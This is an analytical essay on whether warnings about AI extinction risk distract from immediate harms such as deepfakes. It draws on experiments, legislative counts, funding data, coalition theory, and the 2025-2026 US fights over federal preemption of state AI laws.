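The best evidence is on public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

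One group of participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be.

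The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines really had none. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing 69 hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
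| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
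| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the last seven rows, which show the headlines' effect on concern about immediate harms, are positive, and a negative value would mean less concern. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

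The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in the larger third experiment. The estimate there was +0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40. This result is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42 points, but it is compatible with a small one.

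Showing people five headlines in one sitting is a poor test of what years of news coverage do. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings, so the experiment compared people who had just been reminded of them with people who had not. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, whereas editors have limited space and committees have limited time, so they have to choose. The critics worry mostly about those choices, which members of the public recruited through a survey company don't make.

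Some people have read too much into the result. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news item, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

### Laws passed, and laws that might have passed

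American states are a good place to look for an effect on legislation, because they have passed laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks since the warnings of 2023. Dozens of states have a law against some type of deepfake, roughly ten or more times as many as have a law on frontier models. The main frontier-model laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Congress has passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act but no statute on frontier models.

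*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. Newsom feared that SB 1047 would burden the state's AI companies. He also thought that its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive, an objection that near-term harms advocates could have made.

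If talk of extinction had strongly crowded out present harms, legislators should have passed many laws on frontier AI and few new ones on deepfakes, which is not what happened. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI doesn't fit the theory well either, since it dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers.

The counts can't rule out a weaker effect, because they include only laws that passed. A state that enacted three deepfake laws adds three to the total, even if it would have enacted five without the talk of catastrophe. A single frontier bill could also use as much committee time as several deepfake bills, because a deepfake law may add a few words to an existing criminal offence, while a bill like SB 1047 can take months of hearings and lobbying.

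Deepfakes are also an easy subject for legislators, since almost nobody defends sexual images made without consent. Discrimination would be a harder test, because employers, banks and public agencies use the systems responsible and may resist new duties. The record on discrimination is worse, since the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. But talk of catastrophe need not be the cause, since businesses can want simpler law without having any opinion about superintelligence.

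Talk of catastrophe more plausibly displaced other subjects at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with matters close to catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this is normal for an international meeting, because climate summits also spend more time on global warming than on habitat loss. But sexual deepfakes also cross borders, so this explains only some of what the summit left out.

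A better test would be to compare states that debated a frontier bill with similar states that did not, and see which passed more laws on present harms in the same session. California would be hard to match, because no other state has as many AI companies or as much experience regulating technology.

### Who pays, and what the experts work on

Campos and Schiff describe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* how a few donors built up the field that works on extreme risks. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the newly founded Future of Life Institute in 2015. Open Philanthropy soon became the main funder, granting $330 million by 2023. It funded fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations, and quickly increased its grants for policy and governance after ChatGPT made AI a political subject.

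Groups that work on present harms have much smaller budgets, but they did not obviously lose money when warnings of extinction were in the news. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years, or about $333,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years, or $550,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on present harms, though without a timetable. Some of this funding may even have been a response to the talk of extinction.

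Open Philanthropy also supports many causes outside AI, so it is far from clear that it would otherwise have spent the $330 million on biased algorithms or deepfake victims. Campos and Schiff explain that effective altruists judge their grants by comparing the results with what would have happened anyway. If Alice receives a grant and makes a discovery that ten other teams were about to make, the grant has achieved very little. It is fair to apply the same test to the accusation that effective altruists' grants took money from someone else.

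The supply of experts is harder to increase than funding. Campos and Schiff write that demand for the field's few experts surged in 2023. Someone who spends the year studying loss of control can't also spend it testing image generators for sexual content. But a catastrophic-risk fellowship may recruit a graduate who would otherwise have joined a bank or an AI company, in which case near-term harms advocates have lost nobody. We can't tell from grant totals which is more common.

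The critics have a better case when they argue that the money influenced what people work on. Campos and Schiff write that sustained funding let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. The field treated AI risk mainly as a technical problem, which left less room for the public than there is in a movement such as animal welfare. The field's close ties to AI companies may also make funders reluctant to support work that industry leaders would find too hostile. A funder with these habits would probably rather pay for research on filtering an image model's output than for a lawsuit by the women depicted in it.

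Both ControlAI and AlgorithmWatch have complained that this influence extends to government. Paying for an adviser gives the funder access. To show that it also distracts from present harms, the critics would need to identify work on those harms that an office dropped or never started because of its adviser's priorities.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out formally. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has the four effects listed in the table below. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows logically, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

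| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Did talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | They see no evidence that it did. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since the money could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Technology executives dominate the policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. They are prominent, but academics, politicians and others also signed the extinction statement | Probably not. Executives already had power and resources | It could, but companies in many industries behave this way |
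| AI companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence. Google took its Gemini image generator offline over biased and inaccurate pictures | Probably not. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of restricting talk of risks | It could, if companies also played down current harms, though it might invite more regulation |
| Political leaders concentrate on laws for future AI | Mostly not, judging by events up to 2024 | Newsom's veto suggests not | It could in principle |

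They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum and concern about one AI risk can lead people to notice others. They concede that there may be some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Overall, they find the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

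Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral source. Its evidence on legislation is also out of date, because Newsom signed SB 53 the year after his veto. His signing of it makes the fourth effect somewhat more plausible than it looked in 2024, although the number of deepfake laws has also grown since then.

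The paper dismisses the link with investment too quickly. ChatGPT probably does explain the boom after 2022, but people worried about superintelligence helped some of the leading companies get started. According to Campos and Schiff, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Open Philanthropy later granted $30 million to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. If they are wrong, the people who warned about extinction did something worse than distract from present harms, because they helped build companies whose products can cause those harms.

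The comparison with other industries is also incomplete. Swoboda and colleagues mention tobacco and energy companies, which used their power to play down the dangers of their products. The comparison explains why people listen to AI executives, but not why some of them signed a statement about extinction.

The critics' best answer is that talk of catastrophe can change which remedies people consider, even while concern about deepfakes grows and legislatures pass laws against them. Chen's warning that audits could replace stronger remedies is an example. This argument does not require total attention to fall, and surveys of public concern or counts of statutes would not detect a change in the remedies considered.

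This answer is plausible, but it requires the critics to prove many smaller claims about particular decisions instead of one large claim. The UK's AI Security Institute is a promising example for them, because fear of frontier AI helped to create it and ministers later removed bias from its remit. But given the risks ministers kept, concern about national security and policing explains removing bias at least as well as fear of extinction does. Without the fear of frontier AI, there might also have been no institute to test for bias.

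### Do present harms bring more people to act?

Some people who worry about catastrophe have concluded that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. The themes were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

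The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average. This method makes people choose between messages, unlike the rating scales that Hoes and Gilardi used.

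Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk did worst. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues state in their summary that it came last in every group.

Neither camp's themes consistently ranked above the other's. Inequality, a central concern of many near-term harms advocates, was also among the less persuasive themes. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, were moderately persuasive, especially to Trump voters and the oldest participants. People may find it easier to imagine a weapon than a loss of control.

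Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms at work in the case of AI. The test itself has other limits:

- It produces a ranking, so some theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act.
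- Nobody had to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action.
- Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. One badly received line about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the average for mental health.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand policies that would reduce catastrophic risk, and in one footnote they count themselves among the people moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger. So they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to come last. But their theory predicted this result, and they had a professional interest in how campaigns choose their messages. A test in which ControlAI or PauseAI wrote the extinction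 messages would be more convincing.

A British trial had a similar result for extinction but not for jobs. Social Change Lab studies protest movements, and its Manifund application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, sought money for message experiments that AI safety campaigners could use. In March 2026 it reported on a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms and then said how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which suggests they meant their answers, although the total doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

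The American test did not include deepfakes among its six themes, so it offers no direct evidence on whether they mobilise people. The British trial hints that they may, because participants' written answers showed a surge of anger about child safety in the week the Grok scandal peaked. This fits the American result for children, but it also suggests that the rankings depend partly on what is in the news.

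Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms that people already feel, then press for testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They concede that such a campaign could stall after a small win, such as an age limit for chatbots. In that case the focus on present harms would distract from catastrophe, because legislators could tell the public they had dealt with AI and move on.

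## Can the two camps work as one coalition?

A campaign that starts with harms people already feel and ends with rules on catastrophic risk needs organisations from both camps to ask lawmakers for the same things, even if their reasons differ. Two academic theories, neither originally about AI, help predict when such an alliance will hold.

### One rule, several reasons

In the 1980s the American political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain policy disputes that last for a decade or more. He grouped campaigners, officials, researchers and journalists by what they believe, and distinguished three levels of belief:

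- Deep beliefs are basic values, such as how much freedom matters compared with security. People almost never give them up.
- Policy beliefs apply those values to one subject. They include how serious a problem is, what causes it and whose welfare should come first.
- Preferences about instruments concern details, such as whether to use a fine or a licence. People trade these fairly easily.

In Sabatier's framework, shared policy beliefs hold a coalition together. ControlAI and AlgorithmWatch share few of them, because they disagree about which problem is most serious and whether policy should centre on superintelligence. They agree that AI companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves, and both would put duties on developers before any harm occurs. On this theory, an alliance between them should be better at opposing the industry than at drafting a law.

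The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was more hopeful about shallow agreement. In 1995 he described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the deeper theory that would justify it. Judges can agree that a tenant should win her case even if they disagree about what justice is. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy, proposing that researchers with near-term and long-term concerns cooperate on selected projects that would benefit both, while keeping their own outlooks.

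A catastrophic-risk advocate, a women's organisation and a church could all support a ban on the nudification app in the colleague example without having to persuade one another. The advocate could support it as a precedent for regulating developers, the women's organisation because the colleague did not consent, and the church because it considers pornography wrong. But if the legislature then asks whether an adult performer may use such an app on her own photographs, the church will say no and the women's organisation may well say yes. Their agreement on the ban does not help them settle this disagreement.

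### Do researchers in the two fields work together?

Researchers mostly stay within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, to select the papers whose main topic was AI safety or AI ethics, which left 6,442. In a check of 120 of the model's classifications, 109 matched one human reader's and 113 matched the other's.

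The model only removed irrelevant papers, and keywords determined each remaining paper's field. "Deepfakes" and "synthetic content" are on the ethics list, so someone who wrote only about deepfakes would count as an ethics researcher even if they chose the subject because they feared extinction. The safety list includes words as general as "testing".

Roytburg and Miller then looked at who had written papers together, among authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. For safety authors alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics authors 68.2%. It seems odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but the three agree if the calculation counts only authors whose work falls purely in one field. For every safety–ethics collaboration there would then be 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 between safety authors and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 between ethics authors,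 so the share within one field is:

**(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%**

If these authors had chosen collaborators at random, about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within one field, so chance alone doesn't explain the separation. But the calculation apparently leaves out 2,328 authors whose papers matched keywords from both lists. They make up 51% of the network and are the most likely to connect the two fields.

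Roytburg and Miller's finding that a small group links the two fields is also little evidence of a divide. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the nearest figure in their results is for authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and 88.1% of those chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, because a few very well-connected people link most of the network whichever labels its members have.

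Distances in the co-author network also show a smaller divide than the headline figure. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two fields. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to the collection they had used for an earlier review.

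They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. One measured how far the paper engages with the other field's positions, and the other how far it combines the concerns of both. Treating scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high gives four groups:

| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines both fields' concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
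| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a low score can't show refusal, since a paper on bias in hiring software may have no reason to discuss loss of control. The 95.4% also includes papers that refer briefly to the other field, which make up 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of all safety papers. Under 1% of papers are openly hostile, although open hostility is about four times as common in ethics papers as in safety papers.

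The scores are fairly uncertain. The two researchers labelled 272 papers and compared their labels with the model's, using a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own labels where the reasons convinced them, so the second pair of figures isn't an independent check. They reviewed only 100 of the papers in the largest group. If the model misplaced even 1% of that group, the three small groups should have about 34 more papers between them.

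Neither study provides much evidence about lobbying. Two people who write a paper together need a common question, a common method and usually a common employer or conference, but they can sign the same letter if they share only a demand. Most of the staff of ControlAI or the Center for Countering Digital Hate can lobby for the same bill without ever appearing in a conference's proceedings. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship misses other kinds of intellectual exchange, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave lobbying and funding out of their analysis. The studies are better evidence that a legislature will have few people to choose from if it wants one expert to advise it on both sexual deepfakes and loss of control.

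### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Campaigners have found it easier to act together. Two years after people from both camps signed the letter on the deepfake supply chain, a much wider group met in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026 to ratify the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the text in a series of workshops and published it on 4 March.

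The Declaration's 33 principles include the main demands of each camp. Catastrophic-risk advocates get a prohibition on superintelligence, worded almost identically to the institute's earlier *Statement on Superintelligence*, along with off-switches and a ban on systems that can replicate themselves. Near-term harms advocates get rights over personal data, opposition to AI monopolies, and legal liability for developers whose safety controls are inadequate. One principle addresses both camps' concerns by demanding criminal penalties for executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems or ones causing catastrophic harm".

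The signatories say much less about synthetic media. They want clear labels on any AI-generated content that people could reasonably mistake for human work, but they don't mention deepfakes or intimate images. A label would not help the woman in the colleague example, and the principle on executives probably wouldn't either, since she is an adult and her injury is not a catastrophe. Her best hope is the principle on developer liability, if a court accepted that an image generator without a filter has inadequate safety controls. The failure to mention deepfakes is surprising two months after the Grok scandal, especially since a demand to stop sexual ones would probably have offended few of the signatories.

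The names on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) cover an unusually wide range of American politics:

- From the catastrophic-risk side came the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio.
- Consumer and democracy groups included Public Citizen and Common Cause, and the Heat Initiative signed for child safety.
- The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute represented workers.
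- Conservative and religious supporters included the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life, and the Congress of Christian Leaders.
- Steve Bannon signed, and so did Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

The list of organisations contains several duplicates, a travel agent and a website for sports photographs, so a raw count would be misleading.

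AI Now, AlgorithmWatch, DAIR and the Center for Countering Digital Hate are not on the list. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because an organisation may avoid joint statements as a rule or consider an American campaign outside its work. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and now runs the Signal Foundation, signed as an individual. Still, the coalition brought in churches, unions and parents' groups more successfully than it brought in the research organisations that had argued with the Future of Life Institute in 2023.

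The Declaration is a clear case of Sunstein's kind of agreement. Its signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology and democracy, noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies supported the text because he thinks Silicon Valley wants to "supplant the human person and our families". A union may sign because it fears for its members' jobs, and neither it nor Toscano has to accept the other's view of the family or the labour market. Some of the principles also conflict. One protects freedom of speech and another requires labels, and the signatories did not have to decide what should happen when a satirist objects to a label.

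The campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely American voters. Labels on AI-generated content won 77% support, slightly more than the 69% for prohibiting superintelligence until developers can prove it safe. The campaign wrote the questions about its own principles, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

Some of the same people have since set up the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a permanent organisation with more than 50 members on four continents. The Future of Life Institute sits on its steering committee alongside Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network and Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, develop campaign messages and design alternative AI systems. None of its five areas of work is about synthetic media. If it takes up deepfakes, it will probably do so through its policy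 work, where it will have to turn broad principles into requests for particular laws.

### A common enemy in Congress

The alliance has already had one long legislative fight, over preemption. Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, and many technology companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from a budget bill.

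The moratorium united the two camps against it because almost everything either had won in America, apart from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, was state law or a bill in a state legislature. Catastrophic-risk advocates hoped to regulate frontier models in California and New York, and near-term harms advocates had state laws on deepfakes, children's safety and discrimination. They could all oppose the moratorium without agreeing which of these laws mattered most.

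President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no power to cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which the Federal Trade Commission later used as its example of a state law that could conflict with federal rules. Colorado replaced the Act before any court had ruled. The new law is weaker and relies on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

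The alliance faced a harder test on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but this time it offered something in exchange. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

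Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. In November, Trahan published a summary of a further revision.

| Version | What states would lose | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 4 June | Laws on AI development, for three years | Laws on other subjects |
| Bill of 23 July | The power to put new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and protections for minors |
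| Summary of 19 November | Laws weaker than the federal one | Laws more protective than the federal one |

Under the July version, a state could still prosecute the man in the colleague example, because he is a user. Arkansas could probably keep its law on image generators that lack safeguards, since that law covers liability for harm and not one of the three listed subjects. But those subjects are the core of the state laws on frontier models. The two groups' interests in preemption had therefore begun to diverge. Near-term harms advocates had much less to lose on deepfakes than in 2025, while catastrophic-risk advocates were being asked to exchange state rules for federal ones.

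### Leicht's case against the alliance

In *The Flood*, a July essay on AI safety money in American politics, Anton Leicht argues that the alliance led safety groups to oppose a bill that served their own aim. By his account, the June draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and given more money and authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on AI testing. A safety group could reasonably have decided that these gains did not outweigh the bill's drawbacks, but he expected the choice to at least be difficult.

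Instead, Leicht writes, prominent safety groups treated preemption as unacceptable in itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also belongs to the Pro-Human AI Coalition, ran advertisements against Trahan. He says the ads did not mention what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

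Leicht traces this to two decisions. The groups believed that a later bill would be better because public concern about AI was growing. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. He thinks that child safety groups, unions and populists would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier models, so an AI safety group that made such a bargain would lose its allies. This is close to what Sabatier's framework would predict. The allies agreed on what to stop, but their policy beliefs gave them no common way to judge an offer.

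Leicht thinks the bill was never going to pass, and he doesn't claim that the advertisements killed it. He worries more about the next politician who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with unions or children's charities about something else, and who has now seen what happened to Trahan. He proposes more separate safety organisations with different political allies, so that at least some would be free to bargain. He admits that he liked the draft, and he doesn't call either decision unreasonable.

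The groups have some good answers. Leicht himself gives one, which is that Democrats will write most technology regulation, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion. On that view, a safety organisation must join the alliance or have no influence. There were also safety grounds for opposing the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". A group that held this view could oppose the draft without sacrificing its own aim to please its allies. Three years is also a long time to stop states from responding to either kind of danger, because the technology changes every few months.

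### Did waiting pay off?

So far, events have favoured the groups that chose to wait. Within six months, a general freeze on state laws about AI development had become a proposal to leave every stronger state law in place. Trahan responded to the attacks by moving towards her critics, which is some evidence against Leicht's fear that politicians would be scared away from the subject, though we can't see the politicians who never proposed anything. The safety groups can't claim all the credit for the change, because the 203 state lawmakers and EPIC were also pressing for it, and in November voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress.

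The improvement is also still only a proposal. By 29 November Trahan had released an outline of the bill but not the full text. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and the White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A law that lets every state add stricter rules is unlikely to meet that description.

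The allies also differ in how long they can wait for a law, because they don't all expect superintelligence within a few years. For a union or a children's charity, a better law in 2028 may be worth almost as much as a mediocre one in 2026. But if ControlAI is right about the timing, defeating early bills to get better ones later could leave the United States without a federal law when it most needs one. Even so, the June draft would probably have fallen far short of what ControlAI thinks necessary, because by Leicht's own description it was a more enforceable federal version of state laws on frontier AI, and those laws do not ban superintelligence.

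Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, said at a panel on 1 December that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This division would let near-term harms advocates keep the laws they have and give catastrophic-risk advocates a national regulator for a danger that no single state can contain.

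Fiefia's record shows why the camps may be reluctant to separate. His 2026 Utah bill would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, as well as child protection plans if they ran popular chatbots that minors could access. It passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". He plans to reintroduce it. A bill like that gives parents a reason to support rules on frontier models, which they might otherwise ignore. If Congress took over regulation of catastrophic risk and left everything else to the states, advocates of a federal law would have to win votes without those parents' support.
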